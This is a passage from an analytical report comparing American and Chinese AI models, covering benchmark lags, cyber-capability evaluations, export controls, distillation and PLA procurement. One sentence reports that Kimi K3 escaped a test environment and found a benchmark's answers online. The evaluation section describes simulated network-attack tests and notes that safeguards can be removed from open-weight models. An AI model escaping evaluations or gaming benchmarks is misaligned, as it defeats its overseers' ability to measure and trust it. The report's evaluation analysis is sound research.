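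The cost comparison is easier to criticize. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. It chose GPT-5.4 mini after excluding American models that were much weaker or cost much more per token (the short unit of text by which companies price their models). Excluding the expensive American models made a large Chinese price advantage hard to find. Britain's AISI instead compared DeepSeek with Opus 4.5, the American model it matched on hacking tasks. For tasks that both solved reliably, Opus cost $12.50 each and DeepSeek $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much. CAISI's comparison helps a buyer choosing between cheap models, but AISI's is more relevant to anyone who wants to run a hacking agent thousands of times.

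### How the gap can be both 2.7 percent and eight months

The best-known alternative to the eight-month figure comes from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). News reports said that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk to 2.7 percent. The two figures measure different things, so 2.7 percent does not necessarily mean a smaller gap than eight months.

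The Stanford figure uses scores from Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers to the same request and vote for the better one. The Next Web (2026) reported that in March 2026, Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and Dola-Seed 2.0, from the Chinese company ByteDance, had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7 percent of the Chinese model's score.

That percentage means very little, because the zero point of this kind of scale is arbitrary too. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, nobody's votes would change, but the gap would fall to 1.6 percent. It is more useful to convert the 39 points into votes, which shows that people would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. In May 2023 the best American model had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese one fewer than 1,000, according to Fortune (2026), which converts to a preference of about 85 percent or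 more. Judging by ordinary users' votes, Chinese models did catch up a great deal.

Those users mostly judge whether an answer is helpful and well written, and by 2026 many models could write a good email or explain a tax form. Few of them could tell whether a model would succeed at a 20-hour hacking job. CAISI's benchmarks include harder tasks with checkable answers, which separate the best models more clearly. The two comparisons also involve different Chinese models.

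Even on a single test, the same gap in scores can mean different gaps in time, depending on how fast models are improving. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a person would need. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones could. Task length for closed models had been doubling every 5.5 months, so a 1.74-fold increase took about 4.4 months, which is how far the open models lagged. If the doubling had taken two years, the same ratio would have meant a lag of 19 months.

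### Whether the lag is shrinking

Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. CAISI's estimates of eight months in May 2026 and six months in July are both close to that average. AISI saw a clearer change in hacking, where the Chinese models it tested in 2026 were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

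Studies of the lag in open-weight models are also relevant because most of the best ones are Chinese. These studies disagree on whether the lag has grown. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026, slightly longer than the three months it had found for January 2023 to October 2025. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the lag at 6 to 18 months and says it has always been about that long.

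One reason for the confusion is that benchmarks become less useful as models improve. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, scored models on groups of benchmarks from different periods. On an early group, DeepSeek V3 had almost caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4o by December 2024, with 94.1 points against 95.5. But by then OpenAI had released its first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A tester using only the older benchmarks would have reported that the gap had nearly closed, while OpenAI was in fact extending its lead on harder problems.

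Forecasts are just as sensitive to the choice of test. When scaling01 extended the trend lines, Chinese models were projected to overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index, a popular ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis, but never on the Epoch Capabilities Index. More than half of the Intelligence Index's weight is on agents and short coding tasks, areas where Chinese developers have made quick progress. Except perhaps in hacking, the evidence fits a lag that grows and shrinks with each major release better than it fits a steadily closing gap.

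### The joint British and American test of Kimi K3

Kimi K3's launch in July 2026 revived the debate about whether China had caught up. On Arena, it ranked first for front-end coding (building the visible part of websites) and tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on general text, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, none of which tested hacking, and K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them.

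A week later, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published their own results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Their main test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines on four connected networks. The model starts with a foothold inside and has to complete a chain of 32 steps to finish the attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

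Each model got up to 100 million tokens per attempt. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17, and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best American models had completed it in six and seven of ten.

The institutes also used ExploitBench, which scores how far a model gets toward exploiting each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best American models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and K3 for none.

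These results show a much bigger gap than the Arena votes did, but one success in ten isn't negligible. An attacker with a 10 percent chance per attempt would have about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. On a real network, failed attempts might alert the defenders, but the simulation had no defenders or security software, and the institutes had built in a path to the end. They concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

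The comparison also understates what Chinese models offer an ordinary criminal. The institutes tested the American models with some of their safeguards switched off to measure their full capabilities, but the public versions keep those safeguards on. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, and anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its restrictions. The best hacking model available to an ordinary criminal may well be Chinese, even though stronger American ones exist.

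### Kimi K3.1 Pro, Qwen4-Max and the scores in December 2026

Moonshot released an improved model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on October 23, 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model solved 65.7 percent of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 66.4 percent and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2 percent.

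Moonshot had also removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data, because it didn't want to push the limits of what freely available models could do. On the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, the released version solved 81 percent, and Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent. The cuts undid only about a sixth of the improvement since July. DeepSeek's open model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7 percent on the same test, so attackers already had a slightly better alternative. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is still behind the best closed models at hacking.

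The weights came out on November 4, and outsiders could then run the model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models took to match the best publicly available closed ones. It uses scores from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over time.

| Open-weight model | Country | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
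| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | China | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 175 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had first reached on September 1. By December 3, Raschka's same calculation gave a lag of 93 days, counted from September 1, because no better open model had appeared. The lag grows by a day every day until one does, so the reported figure can rise by a month without any change in the models. Counting only to October 23, when customers could first use K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own service, would give 52 days.

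The best American model on December 3 was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368 points. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, had 323, which put it about three months behind Kimi by this measure. China thus led in open-weight models, which anyone can download, but trailed overall.

Kimi K3.1 Pro also did better than scaling01's July forecast suggested. It scored higher on the Progress Index than Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 considers about equal to Mythos Preview. Moonshot published the weights seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, while the forecast had been 11 months. The forecast used a different index, so this isn't a clean test of it, but it is a reason for the United States not to count on a lead of nearly a year.

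Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, released in mid-November, is harder to rank against American models. Alibaba said it outperformed both Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in coding, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). A Korean developers' forum counted the results in Alibaba's announcement and found that the model came first on only 4 of 16 benchmarks (*Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, 2026). Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or a Kimi K3.1 model led on the others.

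Unlike its predecessor, Qwen4-Max is closed (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). That could make future comparisons harder. CAISI downloaded DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and ran them on its own servers, which it can't do with Qwen4-Max. Raschka's figures exclude closed Chinese models, so they could overstate China's lag if one of those models is better than Kimi.

A lead of two or three months would hardly matter in a war over Taiwan, since armed forces usually take much longer to put software into service. A lead that short matters much more to the argument about lasting dominance.

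### What the public tests leave out

Comparing models by release date leaves out those that companies have finished but not yet released. Anthropic's staff, for example, had access to a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Epoch AI and scaling01 both think that using release dates makes the American lead look smaller than it is, because the leading American companies hold back some of their strongest systems and, according to scaling01, spend longer on safety testing.

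Chinese companies also have unreleased models, including the version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that solved 90.5 percent of Moonshot's hacking tasks. The public model is therefore a poor guide to the best hacking system Moonshot could give the Chinese state if asked. Nobody outside the companies knows how many unreleased models either side has, or how good they are.

Developers also tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. For example, Z.ai placed the coding ability of its GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model scored 42 percent on CAISI's private PortBench, where the older Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent. In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), Giulia Neaher of the Stimson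 Center, a think tank, similarly compared distillation to schools that teach students to pass tests.

Models sometimes look up a benchmark's answers instead of working them out. In August 2026, according to Constantin, Kimi K3 got out of a test environment and found a benchmark's solutions online. American developers have the same incentive to seek high scores, so private tests are the better way to measure both countries' models.

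The benchmarks behind these lags cover school mathematics, science questions, programming, puzzles and hacking. For judging military AI, their biggest omission is military work, such as finding a missile launcher under camouflage netting or planning fuel deliveries while the enemy is jamming communications. The testers also ran the models in data centers, not on the small chips that drones carry. Hacking is the only one of these subjects that armed forces practice themselves, but nobody was defending the simulated networks in those tests.

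## Judging whether Chinese AI could overtake

Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones with a small fraction of the computing power. To overtake, they would have to keep improving faster than the Americans. How fast a developer improves depends on its chips, electricity, money and researchers and, if it is behind, on what it can learn from the leader's models. China has a clear advantage only in electricity, and it lacks the chips to use it fully. Judging by the 2026 figures, China is unlikely to overtake through ordinary growth before 2030, though it could well stay close.

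### Chips and total compute

Analysts compare different AI chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (first shipped in 2022) that could do the same amount of arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China made itself. That ratio is about seven to one, while Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts it at nine to one.

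Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, so counting only the chips in China misses some of the compute they use. They rented the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026, according to the Russian site ServerNews, which cites the South China Morning Post. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China itself had the equivalent of roughly 2 million at the end of 2025, so renting may increase the compute available to Chinese developers by about half.

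China's largest data centers are also much smaller than America's. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is one of the largest in China. They identified the cooling equipment in satellite images, worked out how much computing power it could cool, and used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Their uncertainty range is 36,000 to 141,000, and even the top of it is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

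### Chips made in China

Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia produces 5.9 million. Each Huawei chip is also rated for only about a seventh as much arithmetic as an Nvidia chip. Huawei's expected output is therefore equivalent to 880,000 H100s in computing power, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million.

For now, Huawei's main shortage is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. Huawei has relied on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI assumes the stockpile will run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei smuggled in ten times China's entire usable supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

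As Chinese factories make more memory, processors will become the main limit. Huawei's manufacturing partner, SMIC, can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so it fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, Nvidia's manufacturer, does. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

These ratios understate Huawei's chips for some work. When a model writes a long answer, its speed often depends on how fast the chip can read from memory. Epoch AI guesses that one version of Huawei's newest chip will cost about $20,000, half as much as Nvidia's B300, and it has half the memory speed. Buyers would therefore get the same memory speed per dollar from either chip. Huawei also connects 384 chips into a single system, compared with Nvidia's 72. Chinese companies might therefore run models at a competitive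 cost but remain at a disadvantage in training them.

### Electricity, money and researchers

China is building power plants quickly, which could help it narrow the gap with the United States, according to Yew and Wen's *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (2026). In the United States, grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition increasingly limit new data centers, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Even so, American data centers used 184 to 231 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, compared with about 140 in China, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link*.

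Plentiful power lets China run less efficient chips, which partly makes up for Huawei's weaknesses, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips. Electricity would matter much more if China solved its chip problem while American companies were still waiting for grid connections.

American companies also spend far more. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Chinese developers have less income to reinvest, too. Epoch AI found that the six leading Chinese AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

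Researchers are harder to compare because a count would miss how good they are and where they choose to work. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, Dan Wang writes that American companies attract many researchers from China with higher salaries, more compute and talented colleagues. This advantage depends partly on money and chips, and the United States could lose some of it by making immigration harder.

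### How US export controls work

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires companies to get a license before they sell certain advanced chips to China. It can refuse the license or attach conditions. The controls also cover chip-making machines. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains that they affect foreign manufacturers too, because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the best chips, depends on equipment from the United States and its allies.

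BIS has changed the rules repeatedly since October 2022. In October 2023 it closed loopholes that had let China obtain powerful chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. Nvidia responded by designing a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the new rules. President Trump banned H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July.

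In January 2026 BIS went further and began considering H200 sales case by case, as it announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, according to Euronews' *President Trump again eases restrictions on H200 chip exports to China* (2026), and the US government takes 25 percent of the sales. Under the rule in the Federal Register, shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half of that chip's US shipments. Sellers must also meet restrictions on military use, and buyers must screen customers who use the chips remotely.

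Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million Nvidia H200 chips for 2026, but a US official told Congress that Nvidia had sold them none by late February, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The Commerce Department later cleared about ten companies to buy the chips. None were delivered because the Chinese government was steering companies toward domestic suppliers, The Cipher Brief reported after Trump's May visit to Beijing.

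The US government tightened the rules on chips outside China while loosening those on direct sales. In May 2026, BIS reminded exporters that they needed licenses to supply companies headquartered in China or owned by a Chinese parent, wherever the chips were going. A rule in November restricted sales to overseas data centers that serve such companies. It also required licenses for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass chips on, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

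The November rule also treats remote access to powerful chips as an export, so Chinese companies need a license to rent large blocks of them abroad. Cloud providers have until February 17, 2027, to get licenses or cut off access. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or canceled after the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

### Whether the controls slow China or spur it on

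The controls make compute scarcer in China by keeping Huawei's manufacturing partner from buying the best equipment and by limiting Huawei's supply of memory. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that Chinese factories would need until at least 2028 or 2029 to supply as much computing power as 3 million imported H200s.

Smuggling is further evidence of the shortage, since companies would have little reason to take the risk if they could buy equally good chips at home. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI compute.

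Trade records give some idea of the routes. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Such mismatches can have innocent causes, and the category includes ordinary servers. But *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) found that some shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average price of $350,000 to $450,000, which is much more typical of AI servers.

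The controls have probably also helped Huawei by reducing foreign competition. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips run popular models and are beginning to support training, and that developers are releasing models that need less compute. The food-delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*.

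Both effects can be real, since a company can become much more efficient because chips are scarce and still make less progress than it would have with plenty of them. Ending the controls might not end China's support for Huawei either, since Beijing discouraged H200 purchases even after Washington allowed them. The strongest evidence that the controls have not slowed China much is that Chinese models have stayed fairly close to American ones since 2023. But they did so partly with smuggled chips, rented chips and the outputs of American models, all of which became harder to obtain in November 2026.

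### How distillation works

In distillation, developers train one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". A company that wants to copy a rival's coding skills might do it as follows:

1. It collects many programming problems and sends them to the teacher.
2. It saves the answers, including any reasoning the teacher displays.
3. It discards bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
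4. It trains the student to reproduce the remaining answers one token at a time.

Training in the last step tries to make this number, called the loss, as small as possible:

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the problem, yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student gives to that token after seeing the problem and the earlier tokens. Σ means adding up the results for every token. If the student gives a token a 50 percent probability, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At 90 percent it adds 0.11, so the loss falls as the student gets better at imitating the teacher.

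According to Just Security, Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through over 24,000 fake accounts. The Trump administration has also accused Moonshot of using distillation to build Kimi K3, which the company denies. China's government says American companies use similar practices. Distillation is common in the industry, and the dispute is about doing it without permission.

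At 1,000 tokens each, sixteen million exchanges would come to 16 billion tokens, whereas developers of leading models use trillions in the main stage of training. Distillation can therefore teach a capable model useful skills and ways of reasoning, but its developer still needs the chips and expertise to build that model first.

A student model usually picks up only some of its teacher's abilities, and it can't learn from a model that doesn't exist yet or that a company keeps entirely private. Distillation alone can therefore keep a developer close behind, but to overtake, the developer would have to improve the student by other means, such as having it practice on problems whose answers a computer can check.

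### Military researchers who used American models

Chinese military researchers use distillation too. The Reuters investigation *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) drew on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, had analyzed over 60 of the papers, and Reuters found about two dozen more military-linked cases.

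Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare, wanted a model that could handle military software code. They considered outside models unsuitable for classified information, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of code and used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. At the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to create training data for a system that monitors social media.

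Other papers covered weapons more directly. One from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology described shrinking an image-processing model so that a drone could use it to navigate and support targeting decisions after losing contact with its operator. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences ran a distilled target-recognition model on tactical hardware during simulated naval operations. MyJoyOnline's account of the investigation does not identify the teacher model in either case, so these examples show military interest in distillation but may not involve American models.

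The investigation shows that military researchers have learned from American AI, but not that American models made Chinese weapons much better. The papers describe research, and the two American models they name were far behind the most advanced models by 2026. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest model in a family that Anthropic released in 2024. The age of the two models also means that withholding only the newest models would not have prevented this work.

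### The PLA's requests for American chips

Public purchase requests show that the PLA wants American chips as well. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced US-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, for example, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s to use with DeepSeek and Alibaba models in research on electromagnetic and infrared signatures. In 2024, another unit asked for 10 million core-hours of supercomputer time and required the supplier to offer Nvidia V100 or A100 chips.

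The PLA also benefits indirectly from American chips when it uses Chinese models trained on them. McFaul and Bresnick found requests for DeepSeek-based systems to translate documents, coordinate unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. They conclude that slowing China's commercial AI companies would slow its military AI too.

A request doesn't prove delivery, and McFaul and Bresnick say their data can't show how many American chips the PLA uses. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post-Washington export controls*, Nvidia replied to similar findings that the quantities were minuscule, since advanced AI systems usually need at least 100,000 chips. That is a good argument against the PLA training its own frontier model, but a weaker one about military AI in general, because a laboratory can do a lot with 16 H100s and an open-weight model.

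Small orders are also very hard to stop. WireScreen found the A100 chip, which the United States banned from sale to China in 2022, in 177 PLA-related procurement records. The controls caused failed tenders and shortages but did not end the military's access. Export controls are therefore better at limiting China's largest training runs than at keeping a few American chips out of a PLA laboratory.

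### Overtaking through a new method or a leak

China could overtake by finding a way to train AI with much less compute. Many people thought DeepSeek had done something like this in January 2025, when it released a model that seemed remarkably good for its cost. But according to Just Security, it later became clear that engineering alone did not explain DeepSeek's efficiency.

A breakthrough would help China most if it stayed secret and if extra compute added little to it. If American companies learned the method, they could usually apply it with many more chips. Chinese companies often publish their methods and model weights, which makes lasting secrecy less likely. They could change that policy, and Alibaba has already kept the weights of Qwen4-Max private.

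A breakthrough in hardware would be harder to copy or outspend. Huawei's main candidate is LogicFolding, which stacks layers of circuits so that SMIC can fit more transistors into a given area without printing smaller ones. But the first Huawei AI chip to use it is due in 2030, while Nvidia expects to ship chips with stacked circuits in 2028.

China could also catch up suddenly by stealing an American model's weights or the methods behind it. With the weights, it would match the original model on the day of the theft, but it would still have fewer chips to run copies and train the next model. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China steals both methods and weights but remains three to six months behind through 2028 because it lacks compute.

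More compute would change that. Anthropic's *2028* describes a future in which the US government leaves loopholes in its export controls and Chinese companies overtake American ones using American chips. Anthropic competes with those companies, so it has a commercial interest in tighter controls. Still, a Chinese lead is much easier to imagine with both stolen methods and plentiful chips than with either alone.

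### AI that speeds up AI research

The American lead could also grow, because AI now helps develop better AI. Staff from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

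METR's main estimate was that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

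Suppose Chinese developers start six months behind and keep the same pace, while American developers double theirs. After a year, the American developers will have made as much progress as they used to make in 24 months, while the Chinese will have made 12 months' worth. The best Chinese model will then match an American model from nine months earlier, and Chinese developers will need another 18 months to match the best American model of that time.

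The lags measured in 2026 show Chinese models about as close to American ones as they were before Anthropic's acceleration began in late 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came unusually close. Chinese developers have probably sped up too, perhaps by using their own AI tools and training on the outputs of American models. American companies may also have made larger gains in models they haven't released. When progress is speeding up, a steady lag in time can mean a growing gap in ability.

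Parrack argues that compute will matter more as AI does more of the research, because a country with nine times the compute can run many more AI researchers and experiments. One objection is that China might pool its compute while American companies compete with one another. Five American companies held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If they had equal shares, each would have about 14 percent, compared with about 10 percent for all of China. So a united Chinese project could come much closer to a single American company in compute than China does to the United States.

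Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. The redactions make METR's estimate harder to check. They also suggest that Anthropic's research methods would be valuable to a rival that stole them.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In spring 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap—but America's Real Advantage Lies Elsewhere* (2025) predicted that China would likely match American models that year. China didn't, as CAISI showed the next spring when it measured an eight-month lag. The commentary was right, however, that the United States would keep its advantage in total compute.

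The AI Futures Project's forecast of a three-to-six-month lag has been more accurate, although some 2026 estimates fall outside that range. scaling01's July forecast seems to have erred the other way and underestimated how quickly China would match Mythos Preview. Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated Chinese progress, but China has not yet taken the overall lead.

Forecasts for the 2030s are much less certain. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share of world AI compute will rise from about 11 percent to only 15 percent by 2031. A commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives China "a very serious chance" of overtaking after 2030. The commenter reasons that China might by then make its own extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the smallest circuits, just as power shortages slow the United States.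 Chinese factories would still need time to mass-produce chips with those machines, so a working machine would probably give the United States more warning than a surprising benchmark score.

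## Comparing what the two militaries have put to use

The US military uses AI every day on a large scale and has used some of it in war. Most of the public evidence about the PLA concerns what it has asked for and bought, so outsiders can't easily tell what Chinese units use. American forces appear to be ahead, but the comparison is uncertain because the Pentagon advertises its AI while China keeps much of its military work secret.

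### Why a better model doesn't make a stronger force

Before a new model is useful to a soldier, security staff must approve it for classified networks, engineers must connect it to cameras and radars, and officers must learn when to trust it. Its output must then reach a unit with a weapon in range.

A simple calculation shows why the model may matter less than the rest. Suppose a strike succeeds only if the software identifies the target correctly, the network delivers the location before the target moves, a commander approves in time and the weapon hits. If these chances are independent of one another, the chance of success is their product:

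P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

With made-up values of 80, 50, 90 and 70 percent, about 25 percent of strikes succeed. A model that identifies 95 percent of targets correctly raises that to about 30 percent. Keeping the old model but repairing the network so that it delivers 80 percent of locations in time raises it to about 40 percent.

A force with worse AI and better radios could therefore have the advantage. The model matters most where identifying targets is the weak point, for example in a headquarters that receives far more drone video than its analysts can watch. Probasco and colleagues similarly conclude that American companies' lead in generative AI doesn't mean the US military will put AI to use better than the PLA.

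### Five kinds of evidence

Some evidence about military AI is much stronger than the rest. From weakest to strongest, the main kinds are:

1. A request shows what a force wants, and often what it thinks it lacks.
2. A contract shows that the force has agreed to pay a supplier. The product may still arrive late, fail or sit in a storeroom.
3. A parade shows that a machine exists, or at least its outer shell. In September 2025 China displayed pilotless aircraft and large underwater drones in Beijing, but spectators couldn't see how much these could do without an operator.
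4. An exercise shows that units can operate the equipment in conditions the organizers chose.
5. Use in combat shows how the equipment performs against people who are trying to defeat it, though a more capable enemy might succeed where the last one failed.

Unlike a contract, user numbers show that people have the software, but even a million users would not show that it helps them fight better.

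American officials give interviews about their military AI systems, contractors publicize their sales, and reporters find staff willing to complain. The PLA gets no comparable press coverage, so a lack of evidence that it uses some kind of AI is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

### What the PLA has asked for

The PLA's purchase requests from 2023 and 2024 are the most detailed public record of what it wants from AI. Probasco and colleagues selected the AI-related requests from a larger collection by searching for keywords and having a language model read the documents. The model also translated them into English. The researchers then read a large share themselves and checked the Chinese text when they analyzed a request.

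Their definition of "AI-related" covered data storage, virtual reality and smart manufacturing as well as target-recognition software, so the total of more than 9,000 requests is not a count of weapons.

Many requests concerned targeting. American doctrine divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, fixing its location and identity, tracking it, choosing a weapon and a time, striking, and assessing the damage. Most of the Chinese targeting requests covered finding, fixing and tracking. A few were for software to judge damage from aerial pictures. The PLA also wanted systems that combine data from several kinds of sensors.

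The PLA showed particular interest in finding ships and submarines. American submarines tend to be harder to detect than Chinese ones, and they could play a large part in a war over Taiwan. The PLA requested AI that recognizes submarines from sonar recordings or helps torpedoes home in on them, as well as forecasts of underwater temperature and records of normal ocean noise. The forecasts and records are partly civilian science, but layers of warm and cold water bend sound, so a sonar crew that can predict the layers has a better chance of hearing a submarine.

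Other requests concerned satellites, electronic jamming and propaganda. One was for a system that would use a library of video, audio, pictures and text in at least ten languages to produce deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images of people. The space requests were short, so Probasco and colleagues couldn't always tell whether "algorithm" meant AI or the ordinary mathematics of orbits.

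The small budgets and three-to-six-month deadlines could be a strength, since an army that tries many cheap prototypes can drop the failures early. But many of the requests required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which shuts out some of the start-ups most likely to have new ideas.

The study's most important limit is that Probasco and colleagues don't know which projects produced something that worked or which the PLA adopted. The study also covers only unclassified documents and includes no major weapons systems, so the PLA's most advanced projects are probably missing. The researchers did not count how many requests fell into each category because many were vague or covered several tasks. They also left out links to individual requests, which are no longer online, so others can't easily check their reading.

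The Department of War's December 2025 report to Congress supports the general picture, describing Chinese investment in AI for unmanned vehicles, intelligence analysis, decision support and cyber operations. Officials can draw on intelligence that academics never see. But investment is an early step toward putting AI to use, and the department has its own reasons to take Chinese progress seriously.

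### Who wins the contracts

The 2,857 contract awards studied by CSET, Probasco's center at Georgetown, are better evidence than the requests because the PLA had chosen a supplier. But the awards and requests don't match up project by project, so dividing one number by the other wouldn't give a success rate.

Of the 1,560 organizations that won at least one contract, the researchers looked closely at the 338 that won two or more. State-owned companies and research institutes with defense ties made up 11 of the top 15. The electronics group CETC, the aerospace group CASC and the arms maker NORINCO led the state-owned companies.

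Nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers were firms that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those firms were founded after 2010. The firms reporting no state ownership won 764 contracts in total, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. They averaged only about three contracts each, however, and the biggest individual winners were still state organizations.

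CSET concludes that China may have brought some competition into a historically inefficient defense industry. The contract awards don't show whether this worked, because they don't record whether, for example, a three-person software firm delivered a useful target-recognition program. The range of suppliers still matters for American policy because the vast majority of the private firms and research institutions were not under US sanctions.

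### Drone swarms

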